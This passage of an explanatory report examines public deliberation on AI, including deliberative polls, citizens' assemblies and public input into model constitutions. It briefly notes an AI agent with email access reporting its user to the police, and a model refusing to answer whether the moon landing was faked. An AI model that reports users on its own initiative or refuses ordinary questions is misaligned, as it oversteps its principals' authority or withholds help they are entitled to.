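| Germany | 36% | 48% | 11 |
| United States | 41% | 50% | 9 |

Participants made the most progress on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". The share of German participants who knew rose from 40% to 60%. But after a weekend of briefings, discussions and sessions with experts, only 37% of American participants could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work, and 24% knew what kind of data large language models learn from. The share of Brazilian participants who knew how chatbots work fell slightly.

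Chang and colleagues found that scores rose most where "don't know" answers fell most, and suggest that people were learning new facts rather than correcting mistaken beliefs. That is plausible, but people who have become more confident may also guess instead of answering "don't know". If 20% of a group switched from "don't know" to guessing among four options, the share of right answers would rise by about five percentage points without anyone learning anything. The published results also don't compare these scores with the control group's, which would have shown how much people improve just by seeing the questions twice.

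Brazilians knew least at the start and learned least, so the gap between them and the Americans grew from 11 points to 17. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes deliberation will even out knowledge. But the result compares countries, not individuals, and the questions may have been harder or the briefing less clear in Portuguese. Researchers comparing individuals within a country also have to be careful, because people who guessed badly the first time will tend to do better the second time even if they learned nothing.

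Research on other subjects is more encouraging. Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer (2011) studied Americans who discussed immigration online with their member of Congress. Participants' capacity to learn about the issue didn't depend on how much they already knew about politics. Much of their learning came from paying more attention to the issue outside the session, which suggests that giving people a reason to learn matters as much as teaching them well.

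### Did opinions draw together?

Differences between people with more and less education mostly stayed the same after the chatbot forum. Some of the more striking figures deserve little weight because they come from very few people. For example, Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less keen on consistent, predictable chatbots than other Spaniards were. That group made up only about 1% of the 414 Spanish participants, or four people, and the equivalent American group had 11.

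The views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't moved slightly closer together in most cases. The gaps were widest in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Men's and women's views sometimes moved apart. In Brazil, the gap on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 points to 14.

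Hewitt and colleagues compared four American deliberative polls, including the one on chatbots, with conversations with AI models. Across the four polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0 to 10 scale, and opinions overall became slightly less spread out. Arnesen, Tai and Serban point out in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it remains unclear how much the rise in optimism about AI varied between demographic groups.

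### Who talks, and who gives way?

A discussion can be open to everyone and still give some people more influence. Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues studied American mock juries in the 1950s and found that men and people in higher-status jobs talked more and had more influence. Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg found in *The Silent Sex* (2014) that women spoke much less than men when they were outnumbered in groups that decided by majority vote. The gap closed when there were more women or when the group had to be unanimous, so the rules of discussion can make a large difference.

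CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes a European project concerned with a similar danger, which comes from how people expect each other to speak. If a group takes only calm, well-organised arguments seriously, someone who tells a story or speaks hesitantly may have little influence. The project trains facilitators to value different ways of communicating and to notice who holds power in the room.

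Stanford's program probably helps even out speaking time, because it controls the queue and prompts quiet people to speak, but it can't make the others listen. Chang and colleagues compare opinions by education but don't report how long people with different levels of education spoke, or whose arguments persuaded the rest.

Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) tested whether educated, richer or male participants dominated 21 deliberative polls on subjects other than AI. If they did, the rest of a group should tend to move towards the views those participants held at the start. The researchers found no strong or regular tendency to do so. Fishkin invented the method, so more tests by people less attached to it would be useful. The result is also weak evidence about deliberation on AI, where one software engineer in a group of ten may know far more than everyone else.

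It would be fine for the group to accept the engineer's account of how chatbots work, but more worrying if they also adopted her view on whether to tolerate glasses that film them on the bus. Researchers could distinguish these two kinds of influence by checking separately whether the group moved towards her answers on facts and towards her opinions on acceptable risk.

### Estimating informed opinion without a discussion

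An ordinary survey is a cheaper way to estimate what an informed public would think. Political scientists call these estimates "enlightened preferences". Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) is the best-known work on the method.

The researcher needs a survey that tests people's knowledge as well as asking for their opinions, and fits a statistical model to the answers:

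opinion = a + b × knowledge + c × demographics + d × (knowledge × demographics)

The last term lets knowledge affect different groups differently. Knowledge might make graduates much more cautious about AI, for instance, and other people only slightly more so. The researcher then uses the model to predict every respondent's opinion with their knowledge set to a high level and their demographics unchanged. The average of these predictions is the estimate of informed opinion.

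Suppose a survey asks whether employers should be free to screen job applicants with AI.

| Invented figures | Share of population | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who know a lot about AI | 20% | 30% |
| Other graduates | 20% | 50% |
| Non-graduates who know a lot about AI | 10% | 50% |
| Other non-graduates | 50% | 60% |

51% of the population is in favour. If all graduates thought like well-informed graduates, and all non-graduates like well-informed non-graduates, support would fall to 42% (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50%), short of a majority. Asking only the well-informed people would give 37%, because two-thirds of them are graduates. The method is meant to remove the bias caused by this overrepresentation of graduates.

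In American surveys, Althaus typically found differences of several percentage points between actual and informed opinion. Occasionally the majority changed sides.

The estimate may be wrong because people who know a lot about a subject may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Perhaps the well-informed non-graduates in the example read up on AI because an algorithm had once rejected them for a job. Their doubts would then come from that experience, and teaching other non-graduates about AI wouldn't give them the same doubts. If knowledge had no effect on non-graduates, informed support would be 47%, not 42%.

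This could be a serious problem when the topic is AI. People may know a lot about AI because they build it or because they fear it, and the statistical model would treat both groups as simply well informed. The estimate also depends on which kind of knowledge the survey tests.

Deliberative polls avoid the main difficulty of predicting what people would think if they knew more, because they inform people and then ask them, though they change other things at the same time. Each method could be used to check the other. A researcher could use the first survey in a deliberative poll to predict participants' informed views, then compare the prediction with what they said at the end.

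### Who accepts the invitation?

Deliberative polls take far more time than ordinary surveys, and most people decline to take part. In Norway, fewer than 1% of a random sample of 24,001 people participated. Participants resembled the full sample in gender and income, but they were more likely to have voted, and 61% had higher education, compared with about 37% of the sample.

For the chatbot forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people who had already signed up for its online survey panels. A third said they were interested in the forum, and 1,545 eventually attended. Chang and colleagues say the results are "generalizable to the general population of each country" because YouGov weighted them by age, gender and education, among other things. But weighting can't correct for curiosity about the topic, and people who spend a weekend talking about chatbots are probably more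 interested in new technology, or more worried about it, than others of the same age and education.

The control group reduces this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. But YouGov asked them only to fill in another survey, and 74% did, whereas 39% of those invited to the forum attended. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum, when chance would account for about two. It would be much safer to survey everyone invited to the forum, including those who did not attend, and compare them all with the control group, though the measured effect would be smaller.

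The Indian wearables sample was less representative of its country. Only 18% of participants lived in rural areas, where most Indians live, and 45% had a degree, though the lab calls the sample representative of the general population.

The results are still useful because a sample of volunteers can show that people change their minds when they hear arguments, and it will include many more ordinary people than the usual consultation. But the people who don't take part may be those with the least time or confidence, and the polls can't show how their views would have changed.

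### Who writes the briefing?

Even an accurate briefing can steer people by what it includes and in what order. A page on how AI could match refugees with jobs, followed by a paragraph on errors, may leave a different impression than if the errors came first. The rise in support in Norway could partly reflect such choices.

The usual safeguards are an advisory committee and experts who disagree with each other. The organisations that vetted the briefing for the six-company forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights. Some of those who vetted it also answered participants' questions. These safeguards help because participants can ask about gaps they notice, but people who are new to a subject may not notice what is missing.

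The wearables forum also provided a chatbot that answered questions using only the briefing materials. This restriction kept out unchecked claims from elsewhere, but it meant the chatbot would miss anything the committee had missed. More than half of the American participants and 85% of the Indian participants used the chatbot.

Organisers could test whether briefings steer participants by giving randomly chosen groups different ones, perhaps one written by an industry association and one by privacy campaigners. The committee would check both for accuracy. If the groups ended up with similar opinions, the choice of briefing would matter less than critics fear.

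### Who chooses the questions?

Meta chose the countries for the chatbot forum, and all of them had many Meta users. The proposals covered how chatbots should behave, but not what governments should require of the companies that make them. A guiding question in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) is how expectations of privacy will "evolve as Wearables become more ubiquitous". This assumes that the devices will spread and that people's expectations will adapt to them. Participants could choose users, companies, governments or the AI itself to set rules for public places, but not an independent regulator.

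Companies may also like the finding that discussion makes people more positive about AI. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded that the advertising industry and AI companies could benefit from advertising campaigns that teach consumers about AI. Advertisements don't include opposing experts, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect as discussion.

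Sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, though, because support for AI also rose in the Norwegian experiment, which had no AI company behind it. Some answers also went against the interests of Meta, which sells AI glasses. American opposition to glasses that decide when to record grew by 18 points, and support for having no rules in public fell by 12.

Meta has also let Stanford publish the results in detail, including the ones that look weak. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote for Meta that other companies, researchers and governments could use the results. It is less clear how Meta itself uses them. A Meta manager told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its decisions, but that "the commitment is very real". Meta still needs to tell the people it consulted which products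 it changed as a result.

### Is a changed opinion a better one?

People can change their minds for bad reasons, such as wanting to agree with a confident neighbour. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it is fairer to judge the process than which way opinions moved. People who disagree about whether AI should help decide parole might still agree that hearing both sides, questioning experts and talking to strangers is a good way to make up one's mind. This standard is sensible when nobody has the right answers. But a fair process can still end in a mistake, especially if most participants finish it without knowing how a chatbot works.

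An opinion that stays the same after deliberation can be as well considered as one that changes. Stanford's lab makes this point about the many proposals whose ratings didn't change, since participants had heard the arguments against their view and kept it. That may be true of some participants, but others probably weren't listening, and we can't tell the two groups apart from the average ratings.

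It would help to know whether the new opinions last. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and healthcare. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attributed to greater engagement with politics. A similar follow-up of the AI forums could check whether people who had discussed chatbots for a weekend were more likely than the controls to answer the next government consultation.

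## What have citizens' assemblies on AI recommended, and who acted on them?

Unlike deliberative polls, which produce survey results, citizens' assemblies produce recommendations. Assemblies on AI have mostly asked governments to be open about how they use AI and to set up a body to oversee it. Officials have thanked the participants, but there is still no clear case of a government changing a rule because an assembly on AI asked it to.

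The table lists four assemblies and, for comparison, a Scottish event whose participants were stakeholders.

| Event | Commissioned by | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | Connected by Data, a campaign group | 11 | one week | 7 recommendations |
| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | three weekends | 9 "key messages" |
| Citizens' assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | A university's AI centre | 40 | four days | 20 proposals |
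| Civic assembly, Snohomish County, United States, 2026 | County council | 40 selected, 29 at the end | about 40 hours | 35 recommendations |
| Data and AI Exchange, Edinburgh, 2026 | University of Edinburgh | 99 stakeholders | one day | Advice to two governments |

### Two panels that came too late

Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter protesting at the Bletchley guest list, ran a People's Panel on AI in the same week as the summit. According to the group's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), 11 members of the public attended and discussed the AI Fringe, a programme of events held alongside the summit, and finished the week with seven recommendations. The first one listed in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) is a global governing body for AI that would include citizens.

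The list came out on 3 November, the day after the summit ended. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) gave a fuller account of the panel's reasoning two weeks later. No minister had asked for the panel's advice, so nobody was obliged to respond. The United Nations created two bodies on AI in 2025, but neither governs AI, and the UN secretary-general had supported the idea of an international AI agency months before the panel met.

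Belgium's foreign ministry ran the Belgian panel during the country's rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate European laws, in the first half of 2024. It recruited 60 people by lot, and they met over three weekends between February and April. The ministry had also run a panel on European democracy in 2021, which produced 50 recommendations (Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

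EU negotiators settled the content of the AI Act in December 2023, before the citizens' panel on AI began. According to a Democracy Technologies report quoted in *The public needs input, and consensus, on how they should shape AI*, the panel first met a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the Act, and its task was to help shape a broad European vision rather than discuss a particular law. When the panel finished, it found "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the content of the Act (Belgian Presidency of the EU's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*). By then it was too late to amend the Act, but the panel could still have influenced how officials applied it.

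The Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* describes the nine messages as calling for a "responsible, ambitious and beneficial approach" to AI. No politician would oppose that, and it doesn't specify any action. The replies were just as general. At the final event, Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said "we should ensure we leave no one behind" (AGE Platform Europe). A panellist quoted in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* hoped that the group's work would lead to "concrete actions". The Belgian presidency's coordinator, Hendrik Van De Velde, said that society "must be heard" on AI, but didn't say which of the nine messages anyone would act on.

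### Four days at EPFL

The AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. The Center and a private foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for it. No public authority commissioned the assembly.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail how participants were selected. The centre wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over and asked them to complete an online questionnaire. Of the 734 who did, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 names from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

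The adjustment worked fairly well for education. University graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. But the centre suspects that some people didn't answer the questionnaire because they didn't feel familiar enough with AI. As with the deliberative polls, weighting can't correct for this, because the lottery can't select people who didn't respond.

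The group met over two weekends in November 2025. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Olga Baranova, from the technology policy association CH++, also spoke. None of the speakers named in the report came from a union, a company or an artists' organisation, although the assembly later made proposals about jobs and copyright.

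Participants began with eight clusters of issues and narrowed them to five. For each they wrote proposals addressed to society and to policymakers, editing the wording together on a large screen. They asked for:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
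- a label for work made by humans
- more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together

The assembly's deliberations led to different priorities from those in the survey that preceded it. The survey's most popular proposal, with 90% support, was that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. The assembly didn't propose this and chose to label human work instead. Protecting workers made up only 9% of the priorities that survey respondents chose, but the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work. The two groups answered different questions, so these differences don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

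The assembly also asked for secure long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL first among the possible recipients. EPFL had hosted the event, paid for part of it and supplied its main expert. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have made the same recommendation elsewhere, since survey respondents already trusted universities more than any other institution. But the organisers could have avoided doubt about EPFL's influence by inviting someone to argue that the money would be better spent on something else.

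### Where the Swiss proposals run into trouble

A digital signature can't prove that a person made something, as the label for human work would require. Participants suggested using an encrypted signature as proof, perhaps recorded on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but someone could still have a chatbot write a novel, sign it and receive the label. The scheme would also need inspectors or penalties for lying.

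The tax on job losses is hard to apply for a different reason. If a bank buys an AI system, reorganises its branches and cuts 200 posts during a recession, an official would have to decide how many of those losses the AI caused and whether the bank or its supplier should pay. Economists would struggle with this too, so the difficulty isn't a sign that the subject was too hard for laypeople.

Some requests overlapped with what already existed. Switzerland has had a Federal Office for Cybersecurity since 2024, although the task force the assembly wanted, which would include the police, might still add something. Participants also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work, which is close to the opt-out that British creators had fought. If participants had heard from a few of those creators, they might have asked for a licence instead.

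In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to prepare draft legislation by the end of 2026. The assembly's report appeared in February 2026, so unlike the Belgian panel's, it came while officials were still drafting. But the EPFL AI Center promised only to publicise the proposals and explore how they might feed into later debates. The centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the report a "compass for policymakers", but no policymaker has to follow it or explain why not.

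### A county asks its residents

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has about 870,000 people. In 2025 the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS reported that city officials in Everett, the county seat, and in Bellingham, north of the county, were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and write speeches and policy documents. KNKX later found that a Bellingham employee had prompted an AI tool to favour one software supplier over another, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The favoured firm won a $2.7 million contract, $1 million more than the losing bid.

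County councillors Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, proposed a citizens' assembly on how the county itself should use AI. The council approved it three to one. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

The organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address (*A New Way to Hear from the Public*). They drew 40 residents from those who replied, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Participants received $500 each for about 40 hours, plus free childcare. That is about $12.50 an hour, which is less than the state's minimum wage but more than most people get for answering a consultation.

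KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes an assembly in which some members didn't know what a large language model was and others worked with AI professionally. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything", while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, wanted to help the county get the most out of AI. By the end, Moralez could see AI's value for translation, and Raithatha was thinking more about its social effects.

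Over three weekends in May and June 2026, the participants questioned university researchers, a law professor, people from technology companies and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway. In one exercise they acted out an emergency call in which an AI operator failed to recognize that the caller was having a heart attack. Al Hleileh, who runs a company that helps governments buy technology, was impressed by their questions, though his praise deserves less weight because his company sponsored the article that quotes him. One good question they asked was what happens to residents' data when someone buys the firm that holds it.

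The assembly heard from no county staff. Nehring had suggested sending people from the IT department, but the county executive, who runs the administration, kept staff away "to protect the independence of the process". This seems a mistake. The group received a list of AI tools the county already used, including number-plate cameras and a program called Cora, which suggests questions to emergency call operators. Several participants worried that AI would replace the operators altogether. Someone from the call centre could have told them whether there was any such plan, then left before they deliberated.

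The organisers also kept the discussion to the county's own use of AI. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, complained that they were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns". She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach these to the report as an appendix.

### Eighty per cent

Members voted anonymously on their phones and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, each of which needed 80% support to pass. The proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. The organisers sensibly also included proposals with majority support in their report, under the label "broad support". Without these, the report would have given the impression that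 residents didn't much mind about replacing staff.

The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only when it is the best solution, after weighing factors such as the scale of the problem. This is vague enough that even an official who wanted to automate everything could agree to it. Some proposals were more specific, despite the high threshold. More than 95% of members agreed that when an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee should check it by hand and offer a way to appeal.

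The assembly came closest to a technical mistake when it debated error rates. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found it wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. No single limit suits every tool. A camera that misread 5% of 10,000 number plates would record 500 wrong ones, and police might stop some of those drivers. A program that drafts emails could be wrong more often and still save time, if an employee checks every draft. The members seem to have noticed the problem, because the audit recommendation that passed with over 95% support ties how often a system is audited to how risky it is and doesn't set a maximum error rate.

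### What the county did next

The council had promised to receive the recommendations formally. HeraldNet expected public hearings as well, followed by a response stating which proposals the council would or wouldn't adopt, and why. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI, also reports that the council had agreed to respond.

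Members presented their report on 8 July. The council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Mead had already warned that he and his colleagues probably couldn't adopt everything. He told Sanford that it would be "a disappointment if we just look at these policy recommendations and file them away" (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*).

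In November, Mead and Nehring were due to speak at an online event about the assembly. The announcement, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, describes the process and the 35 approved recommendations but names no rule that the county has adopted. The council has formally acknowledged the assembly and promised to consider its ideas, but four months may not be long enough to draft a rule change, hold hearings and pass it.

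Two other legal changes could easily be mistaken for action on an assembly's recommendations. One is a Washington state law, HB 1170, which from February 2027 will require government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems (MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*). The assembly had asked for almost the same thing, so the county will have to carry out at least part of that request anyway. If the county puts up a notice that February, it will be mostly because of the state law.

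The other is an emergency pause of at least six months on new data centres, which the council approved in June (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The pause was binding and covered a subject Rhodes had wanted to discuss, but the council passed it before receiving the assembly's report. It does show how quickly the council can act when it thinks a matter is urgent. Seattle, Spokane and several other places in the state adopted similar pauses in 2026.

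### What the assemblies have in common

All the assemblies that made detailed recommendations wanted a permanent body to oversee AI, with people like themselves still involved. Snohomish's members proposed a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify AI systems by risk. The Swiss group suggested that experts, politicians and citizens monitor the progress of the national strategy together, for example through further citizens' assemblies. The British panel wanted citizens included in the global body it proposed.

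People may want more assemblies because they enjoyed one, but also because an assembly can't write rules for AI systems that appear months after it ends. Mhindra Lukka, a member of the Snohomish assembly, saw the board as a way to deal with problems the assembly hadn't had time to consider.

State officials had similar ideas. In April 2026, a week before the Snohomish assembly began, Washington's state AI task force voted to recommend a permanent advisory body on AI, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The task force had already proposed that police disclose their use of AI and that officers vouch for the accuracy of reports written with its help. Like the assembly's proposals, these combine openness with human responsibility.

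In July, Wasatch County in Utah decided to require people to verify work done by AI (Doerfler (2026), *Wasatch County sets artificial intelligence use guardrails*). In November, Los Angeles County approved standards for every AI system it builds, buys or uses through another company's platform (*LA County Supervisors Approve AI Policy* (2026)).

This overlap suggests that randomly chosen residents can produce proposals that officials find sensible. Even if officials would have thought of the same proposals, an assembly still gives them information about trade-offs. A task force could recommend human oversight without learning that a group of residents was one vote short of opposing the replacement of whole departments.

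The proposals vary a great deal in how much work they leave for the people who would have to turn them into rules.

| Proposal | Assembly | What lawmakers would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system | Snohomish | Which systems count |
| Have an employee check harmful results and offer an appeal | Snohomish | Who hears appeals, and how quickly |
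| Use AI only where it is the best solution | Snohomish | Who judges that, and against what alternatives |
| Create a federal AI office | Switzerland | Its powers and budget |
| Tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Switzerland | How to show which losses AI caused |
| Label human work | Switzerland | How to check that a human made it |
| Create a global governing body | Britain | What powers governments would give up |

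Snohomish's proposals are mostly the easiest to enact, probably because the county asked a narrow question about its own use of AI, which it controls. The Swiss assembly could discuss anything from cybercrime to scouting. But whoever writes a narrow question also decides which concerns are off topic, as Rhodes found.

### The stakeholders in Edinburgh

The University of Edinburgh held its Data and AI Exchange in March 2026. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society, with some from the wider public. They met for a single day, but many already knew the institutions they were discussing, and their recommendations reflect that knowledge.

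University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists the participants' recommendations. They wanted a legal requirement that any private company's access to Scottish health service data benefit the public. They also wanted new commercial data centres in Scotland to set up a trust to share the benefits with surrounding communities, and the British government to clarify who is legally responsible when AI contributes to a harmful medical decision. These recommendations are specific enough for an official to start drafting from. The participants would probably have needed much of a weekend to learn which body controls health data, which is the kind of civic knowledge that most AI literacy courses leave out.

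The stakeholders also had interests. They asked for long-term funding to match the national supercomputer's status as critical infrastructure, and the University of Edinburgh hosts that supercomputer. In both Switzerland and Scotland, a university convened a discussion of AI, and the resulting recommendation would bring the university money. These may be good investments, but a finance minister would be right to seek independent advice.

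The Edinburgh group also recommended that the British government properly fund a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. Its members evidently didn't think a meeting of stakeholders could replace one.

### Weak proposals or weak commissioners?

Poor proposals don't seem to be the main reason for poor uptake, because officials haven't visibly adopted even the good ones. The best of Snohomish's recommendations must be workable, since they resemble rules that other governments have adopted, yet by November the county had made no new rule based on them. Vagueness may explain more in Belgium, where even a keen minister would have struggled to turn the summary of the nine messages into law.

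More of the cases fit the explanation that whoever commissioned the assembly lacked the power to act on its proposals. A campaign group and a university convened the British and Swiss assemblies, and neither organization can change a law. Belgium's foreign ministry could take a message to other governments, but it couldn't reopen the AI Act by itself. In those three cases, even excellent proposals would have needed someone else to act on them.

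Snohomish is the exception, because the council that backed the assembly can pass local laws. But the executive runs the departments that use AI, and his staff had no part in the discussion. Officials who first see 35 recommendations when they are finished can't point out beforehand which would be expensive or are already in place, and may be less willing to carry them out.

Assemblies on other subjects suggest that a powerful commissioner helps but isn't enough. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly that in 2017 recommended liberalising abortion law. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter". Its 150 members, who had lawyers to help with the drafting, produced 149 detailed measures. Macron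 rejected three at once, and his government weakened or dropped many others. The members later gave the government's response poor marks.

The French measures were more precise than anything the AI assemblies have written, and the president had more power than a county council. Unlike France, Ireland had a set procedure that obliged politicians to deal with the recommendations in public. The Snohomish process that HeraldNet describes, with hearings and a reason for each rejection, would come close to this if the council carries it out.

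Even if Snohomish adopts an AI policy next year, it will be hard to tell how much the assembly mattered, since many counties now have AI policies. A requirement that people check AI's work would say little about the assembly's influence, because Wasatch County has the same requirement. Much better evidence would be an oversight board that includes ordinary residents, or a right to appeal an algorithm's decision that uses the assembly's own wording.

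## Can lay people give useful input on frontier AI?

Lay people have already given AI companies usable advice on how general-purpose models should answer questions. Companies and governments have kept for themselves the harder decisions about how fast to develop frontier AI and what chance of disaster to accept. Some political theorists want a citizens' assembly to make some of these decisions. Nobody has tried this, so their case rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

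### A constitution by a thousand Americans

Most public deliberations on AI have dealt with everyday uses, such as smart glasses or parole decisions. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public for principles on how an AI model should behave and trained a model on them (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

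The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, meaning those who hadn't read about it or discussed it with family or friends. A trial run without this filter had produced poor data, even though the researchers had tried to explain the subject. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about the people who know least about generative AI.

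Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers looked for agreement across groups. Polis sorts people by how they vote, and here it found two groups. The score for each statement was:

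score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement scored 0.77 if 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed with it, but 0.59 if 98% of one group and only 60% of the other agreed. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would get in. The researchers chose this cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

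*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the method as a kind of majority rule, with good reason. If a principle would harm 5% of people, spread evenly across both groups, and everyone else agreed with it, it would score 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) and easily get in. The score protects a minority only if its members also vote alike on many other statements, so that Polis groups them together.

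The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model produced pairs of answers to difficult prompts, an AI judged which answer fitted the principles better, and the model learned to prefer that kind of answer. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution, so any difference between the two should come from the principles.

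About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Raters slightly preferred the other model for harmlessness and would choose it in about 53 of 100 comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other refused to answer.

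The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, this result is consistent with what many participants wanted, which was an impartial model rather than one that agreed with them.

This is good evidence that lay people can supply principles a company can use without making its model less capable, but weaker evidence that the model did what they wanted. Huang and colleagues didn't measure that directly, and *C3AI* reported in February 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle. Participants also didn't discuss anything with each other, or say which principle should take priority when two conflict.

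The researchers' technical judgments also mattered. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model couldn't do that. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with email access can now report its user to the police, so it would be useful today to know what people thought about this.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. According to Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who has spent years arguing for citizens' assemblies, asks Anthropic to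 open the next revision to the public.

### OpenAI's grants

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI began by offering ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams for experiments that would each involve at least 500 people in deciding how AI should behave. Possible subjects included medical advice, emotional support and public figures' opinions. OpenAI said the results weren't "intended to be binding", at least for now, and that it cared more about finding better methods of getting answers than about the answers themselves.

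OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the work of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams found that people's opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team repeatedly encountered a small group who thought an AI assistant should not refuse certain questions for any reason, and who were always unhappy with the result of a majority vote.

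The Recursive Public team came from Chatham House, a British think tank; the AI Objectives Institute; and vTaiwan, a volunteer group that has helped Taiwan's government consult people online. They planned to pass the results of each discussion on to the next, because AI changes too quickly for a single consultation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project recruited 1,067 people into an international group, a youth group and a Taiwanese group. More than 700 took part in the online discussions, which were also held on Polis.

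When the international group set its own agenda, at least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. They liked the idea of a permanent global forum on AI regulation, but not a global AI agency. The youth group discussed a narrower question, whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt to local culture on subjects such as women's rights. At least 70% of its voters agreed on only 2 of 51 statements. Most young participants didn't want ChatGPT to follow a country's laws that violated human rights (195 to 74), but a smaller majority thought ChatGPT's answers should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries (144 to 106).

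High agreement on general statements is therefore a poor guide to what people will think of a particular rule. General wording may also explain some of the agreement among the Americans who wrote Anthropic's public constitution. Hardly anyone opposes the general idea that AI should be respectful, but people may disagree when they have to decide whom it may offend.

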